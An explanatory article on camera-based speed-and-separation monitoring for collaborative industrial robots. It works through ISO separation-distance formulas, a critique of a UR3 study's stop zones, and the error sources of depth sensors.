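# Vision-Based Safety Systems for Human-Robot Collaboration Without Barriers

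## What cameras do in a robot cell without a fence

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves a gripper or tool through set movements to lift parts, weld, paint or load other machines. Engineers call the arm, its tool and the equipment around it a robot cell. The arm may weigh more than a person, and its program runs the same way whether or not someone is standing in its path, so factories have traditionally put a fence around it. In a cell without a fence, sensors, often cameras, monitor the space, and the robot slows or stops before it reaches anyone.

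### The fence and its gate

*Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes the usual arrangement, a fence that people cannot get through, over, under or round. Opening its gate triggers an interlock, a switch that stops all automatic movement of the robot and its associated machinery. To restart the robot, someone must close the gate and then operate a control outside the fence. The system does not have to recognise people, because the switch senses only the gate.

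How well a fence protects people depends on how completely it encloses the robot. On 21 July 1984, a hydraulic robot at an American die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US federal institute for workplace-safety research, describes the layout. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a cycle of about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate guarded it, but the rail left openings of 32 inches (81 cm) on one side of the gate and 19 inches (48 cm) at its far end. The man went in through a gap or over the rail, perhaps to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot caught him, stalled, and kept pressing on his chest. A colleague heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The operator died five days later.

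In both accounts, the worker never opened the gate, so the interlock was not triggered. He had finished a week's course on the robot three weeks earlier, and fellow workers had warned him about going in. The employer later closed the gaps with a full fence. NIOSH's December 1984 alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, also recommended motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup, to stop the robot whenever a worker crosses the barrier. Even a complete fence can fail if someone climbs it. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a secondary account, describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan who went over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it.

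Robot-related workplace deaths are rare but have not stopped. AIHA's *NIOSH to Research Health, Safety Implications of Occupational Robots* (2017) reports that NIOSH counted 61 between 1992 and 2015.

### What changes when the fence goes

According to the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), factories often cannot automate a job that needs human intervention if nobody may enter the cell while the robot is active.

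In aircraft manufacturing, for example, Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, compared three layouts for fastening collars on fuselage parts. Behind a fence, a large robot (or one on a rail) could cover a whole part, but moving the part in and out would be cumbersome. A smaller robot behind light curtains, which are rows of beams that detect anything crossing them, would have to be moved several times along the part. The third layout put a small arm on a mobile platform with a monitored zone that travels with it, while a worker follows behind and does the fasteners the arm cannot reach. The benefit of this layout depends on how close the worker may follow, because a larger gap leaves less work that the two can do at the same time. The team analysed the layouts without running timed trials, but their reasoning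 seems sound.

Removing the fence frees floor space only while the robot is slow or standing still. The rest of the time, the robot needs that space to stop in, and anyone who steps into it reduces production.

Restarts are also quicker. With a gate, someone must shut it and operate the control outside after every visit. OSHA's current technical manual for its inspectors allows a monitored cell to resume by itself if the system can verify that no worker is in the space. The sensors must therefore also keep detecting a person who has stopped moving or crouched behind a table. In one of the manual's accident examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and struck him.

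Unlike a camera, a fence also works with the power off and may catch a part that slips from the gripper. In its 1987 guidelines, OSHA advised against proximity detectors working on "television principles" unless a specific analysis showed they were acceptable. Its current manual lists safety vision systems as ordinary safeguards, alongside light curtains, floor mats and laser scanners.

### Four ways of working together

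ISO/TS 15066 sets out four ways for a robot and a person to share a workspace during production:

- In a *safety-rated monitored stop* the robot stands still while a person is in the space. Its motors keep their power, and the control system checks that it does not move.
- In *hand guiding* the person steers the robot directly, for instance to put a heavy box on a truck, and it moves only while they hold down a control.
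- In *speed and separation monitoring* (SSM) the robot slows or stops so that a minimum distance to people is always kept.
- In *power and force limiting* (PFL) the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure of the contact stay below injury limits.

In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part, on complete cells, now contains the material of ISO/TS 15066, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, whose author sits on ISO's robotics committee. He lists hand guiding, SSM and PFL as the types of collaboration. He leaves out the monitored stop, which fits the OSHA manual, where the stop is always used together with one of the other three. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard. In September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025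 as harmonised standards, so a builder who follows them can presume conformity with the Machinery Directive requirements they cover.

The choice between SSM and PFL depends largely on the robot's kinetic energy, which is half its moving mass times the square of its speed. Ten kilograms at 0.25 metres per second carry about 0.3 joules, while 200 kilograms at 2 metres per second carry 400 joules, over a thousand times as much. A PFL robot may detect contact through torque sensors in its joints, in which case it reacts only after hitting someone. A light, slow arm gives the person a push, but a heavy arm at full speed may injure them before it stops. The limits on contact depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away or is trapped, and contact with the face, temples or throat should never happen.

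Clara Vu, technology chief of Veo Robotics, made this argument in The Robot Report and added that even a small arm is dangerous if it carries something sharp. Her company sold a camera system for SSM, so she had an interest in the conclusion. OSHA, which has no such interest, also notes in its manual that PFL applications usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than the robot is capable of. Walter and colleagues preferred SSM even for a small arm because it covers more of the tool's hazards, including non-mechanical ones.

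One reason to combine separation monitoring with power and force limiting (PFL) is speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that integrators typically fix a shared robot's speed for the worst possible collision at that workplace, which lengthens every cycle. It proposes locating people continuously and letting the robot run faster when they are far enough away. OSHA describes it as common for a robot to run at high speed when nobody is near and slow down enough for PFL when someone approaches.

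Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) stops the robot from striking a person, but a person can still walk into the robot when it is stationary.

### From light to brake

The example here is a cell that Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues built around a UR3, a small collaborative arm made by Universal Robots, and described in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). The arm has a two-finger gripper and picks up and places objects on a table while people walk around it, with no fence between them. A Kinect, a camera that records depth as well as colour, is mounted 3.45 m up and points straight down at an area of 4.2 m by 3.1 m. Robots like the UR3 often rely on power and force limiting (PFL), but this cell uses speed and separation monitoring (SSM).

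The Kinect takes a colour image and measures the distance to each point by sending out infrared light and detecting what reflects back. A surface that reflects too little light, such as the dark jeans in Vu's example, gives no reading.

The image then goes to a convolutional neural network, a model trained on example pictures, which draws a box around each head it finds. In this approach, called recognition-based detection, the system reacts to what the model classifies as a person. A tracking program follows each box from frame to frame and predicts the person's position when the network briefly fails to detect them. The software uses the depth reading and the camera's known position to calculate where the person is relative to the robot's base. It then compares that position with the boundaries of the zones around the arm. A formula sets these boundaries based on how far a person and the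 robot can travel before the robot stops.

In the cell's basic mode, the robot runs at full speed, at half speed or not at all, depending on which zone the nearest person is in. The vision system sends the person's position and zone to the robot controller through ROS, a widely used set of robot software, and the controller changes the speed.

Finally, the arm has to stop, while the person may still be walking towards it. The UR3 makes a protective stop in which the motors stay on and hold the arm in position, so that it can resume when the person leaves. Larger machines need more careful braking. OSHA warned in 1987 that simply cutting the power could let an arm drop or fling its workpiece, and recommended dynamic braking, which counteracts the arm's inertia. Walter and colleagues explain that a slow arm can stop almost at once, while a fast one has much more energy to lose and its stopping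 distance varies with load and posture. They also allow for the friction brakes taking over and the arm leaving its planned path.

Designers of older safeguards aimed to make them fail-safe, so that a fault inside the device would not lead to an accident and in some cases would shut the robot down. A vision system can miss a person even when the camera and computer are working normally and the image is sharp. A fail-safe circuit then has no fault to detect, and the robot continues at full speed even though every later part of the system works.

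### Three jobs for a camera

How much a missed person matters depends on what the camera is for. A camera can be part of a *safety-rated monitor*, whose output slows or stops the robot. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, say that external observer systems built into the cell perform SSM. People's safety depends on such a system, so its builder has to show that it works reliably enough, and good images alone don't show this. The standards grade this reliability in Performance Levels. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a device's operating principle often rules it out as a safety component, although a technology that doesn't qualify at one time may qualify some years later.

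A camera can also be purely *advisory*, with no means of acting on the robot. OSHA mentions cameras that let workers watch from a distance where equipment blocks the view. Systems that sound a horn or record near misses are also advisory. If such a system fails to detect someone, it gives no warning, and the actual safeguard still has to stop the robot. Problems arise when staff treat the advisory system as that safeguard. The 1987 guidelines accept audible and visible warnings only in addition to other protection.

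Other cameras guide the robot's work by finding parts, checking their alignment, and directing the gripper. Factories used vision this way for years before anyone trusted it with safety. A vision error sends the arm to the wrong place. Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In these robots, an error in the image can affect the whole motion. A separate safety monitor should still stop the arm before it reaches someone, unless whatever caused the error also affects the monitor.

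One camera can do two of these jobs at once, as the Kinect in the UR3 cell sometimes does. The pick-and-place routine is programmed in advance and needs no camera, so in the basic mode the Kinect acts only as a monitor, though the paper reports tests of detection and timing, not a certification. The software also adds each person as a solid object to a simulated copy of the workspace. In an optional obstacle-avoidance mode, the robot slows to a tenth of its speed when someone comes close and looks for a path round them, with no protective stop. The same detections then protect the person and steer the arm, so if the network misses someone, the robot neither slows down nor goes round them. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues ran their experiments only in the basic mode, so how often this would happen is unknown. Walter and colleagues decided against avoidance because a swerving robot must still be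 able to stop if the equipment fails partway through, and they saw no way for swerving to let people work closer than a fast stop already does.

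## Setting the separation distance and the robot's response

The formula behind the UR3's zones adds up the distances the person and the arm can travel while the system reacts and the arm brakes. It also adds a margin for late detection and measurement errors by the sensor. The result is the protective separation distance, the smallest distance between a person and the nearest moving part of the robot at which the robot can still stop in time.

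### The formula

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms as ISO/TS 15066 defines them. If the person and the robot each approach at a constant speed and the robot brakes evenly, the sum is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r T_s/2 + C + Z_d + Z_r

where

- v_h is the person's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react and T_s the time the robot takes to stop. The person walks during both, so v_h(T_r + T_s) is the distance the person covers.
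- v_r is the robot's speed, and v_r T_r is how far it moves before it starts to brake.
- v_r T_s/2 is the braking distance. The speed falls steadily to zero, so on average the arm moves at half its starting speed.
- C is the intrusion distance, added because part of a body, such as an outstretched arm, can pass the boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person, and Z_r the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

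Walter and colleagues write the distances travelled as integrals over time. This makes no difference at constant speeds, but it lets a system that measures actual speeds recalculate the separation distance continuously, which ISO/TS 15066 permits. Without those measurements, a system has to use worst-case values.

The person's speed is usually set at 1,600 mm/s, a walking pace. This value comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place safeguards (current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, 2024). The standard covers people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling, so someone who trips towards the robot may reach it sooner than the formula allows. Walter and colleagues used 2,000 mm/s and found that even this speed required a lot of space. They also point out that a system measuring live speeds can overreact to a quick hand movement, because the formula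 treats every part of the body alike. A hand can briefly move faster than 2,000 mm/s, but it can't go beyond the arm's reach unless the rest of the body follows.

The 2024 edition changed some terms. *Parallel approach*, by the sensor maker Leuze, gives the edition's general formula as S = K × T + D_DS + Z, where K is the approach speed, T is the total response time, D_DS is the new name for the intrusion distance, and Z is a supplement.

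### The UR3's 800 millimetres

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues used speeds of 1,600 mm/s for the person and 500 mm/s for the arm, half its rated speed. They measured an average reaction time of 28.3 ms and took a stopping time of 400 ms from the robot's manual. They left out C, Z_d and Z_r. The person's movement accounts for 685 mm of the separation distance, the arm's movement before braking for 14 mm and its movement during braking for 100 mm. The total is 799 mm, which they rounded to 800 mm.

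The stop zone therefore extends 800 mm from the robot's base. The half-speed zone adds another 750 mm, out to 1,550 mm.

The person's walking accounts for most of the 800 mm, so the response time matters far more than the arm's speed. Each additional 100 ms of reaction time adds 210 mm to the distance. Halving the arm's speed again, to 250 mm/s, would save only 57 mm if the stopping time stayed the same. Larger and faster robots need much more room. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated a distance of 2.922 m for an arm moving at 2.5 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, again without C or the uncertainties. Their figures imply about a second of reaction and stopping time, during which the person covers 1.6 m.

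The safety calculation also depends on the half-speed zone, because the 500 mm/s in the formula applies only if the robot has already slowed down. If the camera first detects someone at the inner boundary, the arm may still be moving at 1,000 mm/s. With the same times, the separation distance is then 914 mm, and the arm would probably also take longer to stop from full speed.

### Measuring from the base or from the gripper

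The formula gives a distance to the nearest moving part of the robot, but Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measured it from the base. ISO defines the separation distance as the shortest distance between the detection zone and the hazard zone, and the hazard zone of a moving machine covers the range of its moving parts. The UR3's arm reaches 500 mm from the base, or 662.8 mm with the gripper, so when it is fully extended toward a person standing on the 800 mm line, the gripper is only 137.2 mm away.

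The stop zone would extend about 1,460 mm from the base if measured from the gripper at full reach. This figure is the sum of the paper's 800 mm and 662.8 mm and does not appear in the paper itself.

A more generous reading makes the correction smaller. An arm at full stretch can't move any further out, so if the zone starts at the limit of its reach, the 114 mm allowed for the robot's own movement is arguably unnecessary. Without it, the boundary lies at about 1,350 mm. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues also note that their pick-and-place routine never extends the arm fully, though they don't say how far it does extend. Even if the gripper stayed within 400 mm of the base, the boundary would have to be at nearly 1,090 mm. A boundary of 800 mm would be enough only if the arm hardly left its base.

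A stop zone of 1,460 mm would cover almost all of the present half-speed zone. A new half-speed zone of 750 mm would then have to extend to about 2,210 mm, which is beyond the camera's view. The camera covers an area of 4.2 m by 3.1 m, so if the base is in the middle of the picture, the view ends 2.1 m away in one direction and 1.55 m in the other. On the sides where it ends at 1.55 m, the robot would have almost no room to slow down before it had to stop.

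### The missing arm's length

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues dropped C because they read it as applying only to devices installed parallel to the robot's vertical axis, such as an upright light curtain, and not to an overhead camera. That restriction is inconsistent with the current standard, in which ISO defines C as how far a part of the body can move through or past a safeguard before the safeguard responds, whichever way the safeguard faces. Leuze includes C in the formula for a parallel approach, where people walk along the plane of the detection zone, much as they walk across the floor under the Kinect. DIN's *Sécurité des machines*, a correction sheet from the German standards body, also includes C in its formula for distances that the system recalculates as the machine moves.

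There is a more practical reason to keep it in the UR3 cell. The neural network detects heads, and the system measures the distance from the robot to the head. Since the robot works on a table, someone who wants to pick up a part will probably stop at the edge and reach across. Their hands will then be closer to the robot than their head is, and the system doesn't measure where the hands are.

The amount to add depends on the arrangement. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, when a person walks straight at a detection zone, the 2024 edition bases the distance on whether they could reach over, through or under it. For a parallel approach, it uses fixed values. A builder would have to take the value from the clause that fits the cell. Those clauses suit devices with a known detection capability, which ISO defines as the ability to detect a specified test piece. It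 isn't obvious that a network that finds heads has a known detection capability for hands.

A conventional figure for the reach of an adult's arm is 850 mm. Adding it to the 800 mm gives a rough stop distance of 1,650 mm from the gripper, or about 2,310 mm from the base with the robot at full reach. The stop zone alone would then be larger than the camera's view. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact allowance for reach. Even on the generous reading of 1,350 mm, adding just over 20 cm takes the boundary past the nearer edges of the picture, and nearly anyone can reach further than that.

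The two uncertainties, Z_d and Z_r, are also missing. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues call them negligible but say they lacked the information to evaluate them. A depth camera's error in locating a person depends on the sensor and may not be negligible.

### Does the robot stop in time?

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues consider the case in which the arm is fully extended and someone crosses the 800 mm line, walking straight at the gripper. At 1,600 mm/s, the person covers the remaining 137.2 mm in 85.8 ms. They first compare this with the 28.3 ms reaction time and conclude that the robot would react before the collision.

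That is true, but the robot has only begun to react by then. With the values that gave the 800 mm, it needs another 400 ms to stop, and the person walks 685 mm in the full 428 ms. The gripper would still be moving when the person reached it.

The claim that the robot can stop safely therefore depends on the team's measured stopping times, which were much shorter than the manual's 400 ms. The robot stopped in 63.7 ms on average with one person in the scene and 76.2 ms with two. Both are below 85.8 ms, and the authors conclude that a timely stop "can be guaranteed". They explain that the manual's figure applies when the robot loses power, whereas their system keeps the motors on and actively holds the arm in its last position.

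The explanation seems plausible, but the measurements aren't enough to guarantee that every stop is fast enough. They are averages over two one-minute tests for each number of people, with 20 zone changes per test, and the paper doesn't report the slowest stop. ISO defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum and notes that it typically includes a tolerance. With two people, the average is only 9.6 ms below the limit, enough time to walk about 15 mm. If any stop took over 9.6 ms longer than average, it was too slow. The second person added 12.5 ms to the average. If a third added as much, the average itself would exceed the limit, at 88.7 ms.

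The measurement has a larger gap at the start, because the clock began only when the vision system sent the message that someone was in the stop zone. By then the camera had taken the picture, the network had found the head and the software had worked out the zone. ISO counts from when the sensing function is triggered. The difference matters because the person walks during all of these steps.

A delay of one camera frame is enough to use up the margin. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes a picture every 33 ms, so someone who crosses the line just after one picture doesn't appear inside it until the next. Adding 33 ms to the measured averages gives about 97 ms for one person and 110 ms for two, but only 85.8 ms is available. In those times a person walks 155 mm and 175 mm, and the gripper is 137 mm away. The team did not measure these totals, which are calculated from the published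 figures and leave out the time the network needs. The person walks another 53 mm for each frame in which the network misses them and the tracker doesn't fill the gap.

The formula's reaction time of 28.3 ms was also too low. When Amaya-Mejía and colleagues timed the change between full and half speed, they measured 35.6 ms with one person and 53.5 ms with two. They attribute the difference to the time needed to decide which zone each person is in and add them to the simulated workspace, which the first estimate left out. The table shows how correcting the calculation step by step changes the stop zone, keeping the manual's 400 ms.

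| Calculation for the UR3 | Distance from the gripper | Distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 137 mm at full reach | 800 mm |
| The 800 mm measured from the gripper at full reach | 800 mm | 1,463 mm |
| Reaction time of 53.5 ms, plus 33 ms for one frame | 922 mm | 1,585 mm |
| An arm's reach of 850 mm as well | 1,772 mm | 2,435 mm |

The UR3 would not necessarily have hit someone in the tests. In the worst case, a person walks straight into an arm that is pointing at them at full stretch, and the test routine avoided full stretch. The arm is also small and moves slowly. But the published times don't show that it always stops before contact. Showing that would require timing many stops, from the moment a person crosses the line until the arm is still, at the longest reach and heaviest load that the job involves, and using the slowest time.

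A proven fast stop would reduce the separation distance. If the whole response took no more than 110 ms, the person's movement would add only 175 mm, and the person's arm reach would be by far the largest part of the distance. Improving hand detection would then save more space than improving the brakes.

### Stopping and starting again

Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop. In category 0, the robot loses power immediately and its mechanical brakes stop it. In category 1, the motors bring the arm to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on. The UR3's protective stop is category 2.

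The stop category affects how much space the robot needs. The arm can stay on its planned path during a controlled stop, but in a category 0 stop each joint brakes independently, so the arm may leave that path. Walter and colleagues found that the space the arm could sweep through is usually larger in a category 0 stop. Manufacturers publish worst-case stopping distances for different loads, speeds and extensions of the arm. For the KUKA arm in their example, Himmelsbach and colleagues used a base joint rotation of 5.193 degrees after a category 0 stop at full speed. At a radius of 800 mm, this rotation moves the end of the arm 72 mm.

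A controlled stop depends on working motors and a working controller. If either fails, the robot may have to rely on its brakes. Setting the separation distance based only on the controlled stop is therefore risky, even if the robot nearly always stops that way.

After a category 2 stop, the arm can continue within moments, which helps output but makes the decision to restart more important. ISO requires additional measures against an unexpected restart wherever a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space. If the space has no sensor to detect people inside, the builder has to check whether someone there could reach the reset or start button, and place the safeguards to prevent anyone inside from reaching it. A robot that restarts automatically relies on the sensors to confirm that nobody is left inside.

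In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) built such an automatic restart for a UR16e, a larger arm from the same maker. An ordinary camera covers the front and sides, and a wall protects the back. The robot stops when someone appears in the middle half of the picture and slows down when they are in the outer quarters. If the person moves from the middle to the side, the robot restarts slowly. It returns to normal speed only after three seconds without a detection.

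The three seconds cover brief failures to detect someone who is still there, but if a person crouches behind a table for longer, the software treats the area as empty. The zones are also set as fractions of the picture's width, so a person's distance from the robot at the boundary depends on where they stand relative to the camera. A builder would therefore still have to check the boundary against the formula.

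The test scenario can be used to estimate how much time the slow zone saves. The robot does six cycles of 10 seconds each. After the first, a person spends 10 seconds at the side, 10 in the middle and 10 at the side again. If the robot stopped whenever anyone was in view, it would lose at least 30 seconds. Because it runs at half speed while the person is at the side and stops only while they are in the middle, it loses about 20 seconds. These figures are estimated from the settings, not measured.

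### Fixed zones, moving zones and steering around people

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues propose three ways for the UR3 to respond to a person, but all of their experiments used the first, which uses fixed zones. The other two keep the robot working longer when someone is near, but their safety is harder to establish.

Fixed zones are easy to draw on a floor plan and to check, but they waste space. The boundary has to cover everywhere the arm might go, so the robot stops for a person on its left even when the arm is reaching to the right.

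In the second mode, the stop zones move with the arm. When someone comes within 800 mm of the base, the robot slows to a quarter of its speed instead of stopping. It stops only if the person's horizontal distance to its wrist or elbow falls to 200 mm or less. This lets a person work on one side of the table while the arm operates on the other.

The 200 mm is hard to justify with the formula. At a quarter speed, with the same reaction and stopping times as before, the formula gives about 740 mm. The team instead derived the 200 mm from the 85.8 ms collision time, so it depends on the same fast stop that their tests didn't fully establish. With the two-person average of 76 ms and one camera frame, a person walks 175 mm before the arm stops, and the arm may move up to 27 mm towards them. These distances add up to about 200 mm, which leaves no allowance for detection time or an outstretched hand.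 The gripper also adds 163 mm to the arm's reach, so if it points at the person, a boundary 200 mm from the wrist may be less than 40 mm from the gripper's tip.

Walter and colleagues describe a more careful way to make a zone follow a robot. Their software divides the space around the arm into small cubes, called voxels, and marks every cube the robot might occupy if it had to stop at that moment. It first follows the planned path for as long as the sensors need to react. Then it works joint by joint from the tool back to the base, adding the space each joint could sweep through while braking. It takes the braking distances from the manufacturer's tables and includes every combination, since one joint may stop sooner than another. It also marks any cube that a part only touches, so that thin parts aren't missed, and finally widens the result by the uncertainty in the robot's position. The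 robot stops when this volume meets a second one that represents the person.

The resulting volume includes the tool and whatever the robot is carrying, which the UR3's circles around two joints do not. Calculating it requires either knowing the robot's path in advance or covering every path a sensor might lead it to take. The standard has also moved in this direction. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists dynamic separation distances among the additions to the 2024 edition, whether or not the person's direction of approach is known.

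The third mode is the obstacle avoidance described earlier, in which the UR3 slows to a tenth of its speed and steers around the person without a protective stop. ISO's definition of speed and separation control allows a machine to keep its distance by changing its path as well as its speed, so steering could qualify. But at a tenth of its rated speed, the robot moves at about 100 mm/s while the person walks at 1,600 mm/s, so it can't keep its distance from someone walking toward it. If it never stops, contact is possible, and the builder would have to show that the force and pressure stay within the limits for power and force limiting (PFL).

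That combination may well work. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe work by Lucci and others in which a robot uses both methods and stops completely only on contact, which increases output. However, the UR3 paper includes no measurements of contact force or of how long the search for a new path takes.

### Speed, zone size and output

A faster robot needs a larger protective zone, which people will walk into more often. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off at Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. They calculate stopping time as the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. The required distance therefore rises more steeply as speed increases, because a faster arm takes longer to stop and travels farther while stopping.

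Made-up but reasonable values show how the required distance grows with speed. Suppose the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at 4 m/s² and C is 0.5 m. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs a distance of 1.15 m, at 1 m/s about 1.55 m and at 2 m/s about 2.5 m. Braking twice as hard would reduce the last distance to about 1.9 m. Braking that hard may not be possible with heavy loads, because the drives, fixture and workpiece also have to withstand it.

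The best zone size therefore depends on how many people pass by. In a quiet corner, a large zone and a fast robot give the highest output. Next to a busy walkway, the same zone causes repeated stops, and a slower robot with a smaller zone may get more done. Builders usually size the zone for the worst case because nobody knows the traffic when the cell is set up.

Bajrami and colleagues mounted a depth camera in two working cells at two companies, where laser scanners provided the protection. Over several shifts, their software recorded where people were and whether they were working at the cell or just passing. It then replayed these movements against several possible zones and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. The software recommends the zone with the least total time lost to stops and reduced speed. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone changes the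 scanner, so a camera error can't make the cell unsafe.

People mostly stood in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the zone. In one cell the method cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Across the two cells, productivity rose by 9 percent on average.

The 9 percent comes from real production, which is rare in this field, but the evidence is limited, and the authors call the result indicative. Because of non-disclosure agreements, they published only aggregated data, and they don't say how much each cell gained or how much of the gain came from fewer stops. Replaying old movements also assumes that people would walk the same way around a different zone, which is doubtful where workers have learned, or can see from markings, where the robot stops for them.

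Reported figures are much larger for zones that change while the robot moves. Bajrami and colleagues report that Scalera and others, in a 2022 article, cut total task time by up to 26.5 percent compared with a similar dynamic method and by up to 60.8 percent compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066. The controller used by Scalera and others calculates the quickest possible stop from the robot's dynamics and motor limits, and keeps adjusting the zone to match. Bajrami and colleagues say that the results assume idealised perception and that such controllers are typically validated in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory.

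These figures are reductions in task time, while the 9 percent is an increase in output. Cutting task time by 26.5 percent allows 36 percent more output, and cutting it by 60.8 percent allows about two and a half times the output. Both are best cases. An earlier experiment by Scalera and colleagues, which used a Kinect to locate people during a shared sorting job, shortened the task by 10 percent, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues. That allows about 11 percent more output, close to the result from the two factories. A company replacing fixed zones can probably expect a time reduction nearer 10 percent than 60, unless people are in its robot's way for much of the day.

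Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest another way to shorten the separation distance. Driverless vehicles that deliver parts also trigger the robot's stop zone, and the system treats them as people. If a thermal camera could tell the two apart, the formula could leave out the distance a person would walk when a vehicle approaches. At a robot speed of 2.5 m/s, they estimate that a vehicle could pass about 2 m closer without slowing the robot. They note that the system might mistake a vehicle with a warm motor for a person, which would only waste time. Mistaking a person for a vehicle would be worse, because the system would remove the largest part of that person's protective distance. The same could happen to someone walking behind a vehicle. In their tests, the wide-angle version of the sensor could not distinguish a person from the background beyond 2 m.

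Even a demonstrated gain may not persuade a company to change its zones. Bajrami and colleagues found only two test customers, and both took considerable persuading. Companies worried about data protection, and they didn't want to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change means a new risk assessment. The team cites a survey of German system integrators, which shares an author with their own study. In it, 66 percent said safety data would help them with risk assessment, but only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful before a cell goes into service, when there is no approved zone to reassess. But the traffic they measure doesn't exist yet at that stage, and the pattern differed noticeably even between their two cells.

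## Choosing and placing the sensors

The separation formula has a term, Z_d, for errors in measuring a person's position, but Amaya-Mejía and colleagues left it out for the UR3. How large Z_d should be depends on how the sensor measures distance and where the builder mounts it. Some errors are too large for any margin to cover, because they shift the person's measured position by a metre or leave the person out of the data.

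### Stereo cameras and projected patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart, so a nearby object appears at a slightly different place in each picture. This shift, the disparity, gets smaller as the object moves away. The distance to the object is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the disparity in pixels. The software has to find the same point in both pictures, and it never matches them perfectly. If the match is off by δ pixels, the distance is off by about

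ΔZ = Z²δ/(fB)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. A hypothetical but reasonable camera might have a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 10 cm apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel. For a person 2 m away, the disparity is 30 pixels and the error is 17 mm. At 4 m, the disparity is 15 pixels and the error is 67 mm.

If this camera looks across the cell from 4 m away, with the person and the robot one behind the other, the full 67 mm error affects the measured gap between them. The UR3's stop distance then rises from 800 mm to 867 mm. But the 67 mm assumes a typical error of a quarter of a pixel, and a safety margin has to cover nearly every case. Allowing for three times that error adds 200 mm instead, which brings the stop distance to 1,000 mm.

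The error matters much less with the camera overhead. The UR3's camera hangs 3.45 m up, so the head of someone 1.7 m tall is 1.75 m below it. The example camera has an error of 13 mm at that range, but most of it is vertical, so the horizontal position of a head 0.8 m to the side is off by only 6 mm. Leaving out Z_d therefore probably made little difference for ordinary measurement noise.

Wrong matches cause much larger errors. Plain overalls or a blank wall give the software little to match, and on a repeating pattern such as a floor grating it may match the wrong repeat. Stereo cameras also need enough light. Industrie-Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* gives a minimum of 300 lux for SafetyEYE, an early camera system from Pilz.

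A structured-light camera replaces one of the two cameras in a stereo pair with a projector that casts an infrared pattern, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains. It can measure blank surfaces in the dark, but it uses the same geometry as a stereo camera, so its error still grows with the square of the distance. The UR3's Kinect is probably of this type, because it returns no depth at the borders of the picture and Amaya-Mejía and colleagues attribute this to a "disparity effect". They also say the missing depth caused most of their system's failures to place people in the outermost zone.

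Reading the depth at the wrong spot could also cause a large error in the UR3 cell. Suppose the base is directly under the camera, a person's head is at the 800 mm line, and the software takes the depth of the floor beside the head. It then uses 3.45 m instead of 1.75 m and places the person 1,577 mm from the base. That is just outside the half-speed zone, so the robot would run at full speed.

### Time-of-flight cameras

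A time-of-flight camera emits infrared light and calculates distance from how long the light takes to return. Light travels a centimetre and back in 67 trillionths of a second, which is hard to time directly. Many cameras therefore emit regular pulses and measure how far the returning pulses lag behind the outgoing ones. The German sensor maker SICK describes this phase-shift method in its product document *Visionary-T DT*.

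Time-of-flight cameras measure distance with repeated light pulses, so a distant surface can register as a near one. At 20 million pulses a second, a surface 8 m away gives the same reading as one 0.5 m away, and a wall across the hall could stop the robot. Cameras often add a second pulse rate to tell the two distances apart.

Dark clothing, such as the jeans Clara Vu of Veo Robotics warned about, is more dangerous because a camera can't time light that doesn't come back. This limit applies despite the promise in SICK's document of a detailed image virtually regardless of surface.

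Polished metal can reflect the light away from the camera, which leaves a hole in the image, or onto another object, which then appears to lie behind the metal. Some light may also bounce off a wall or a steel table before reaching a person, and so travel further than the direct light. The camera combines the two and places the person too far away, so the robot stops late.

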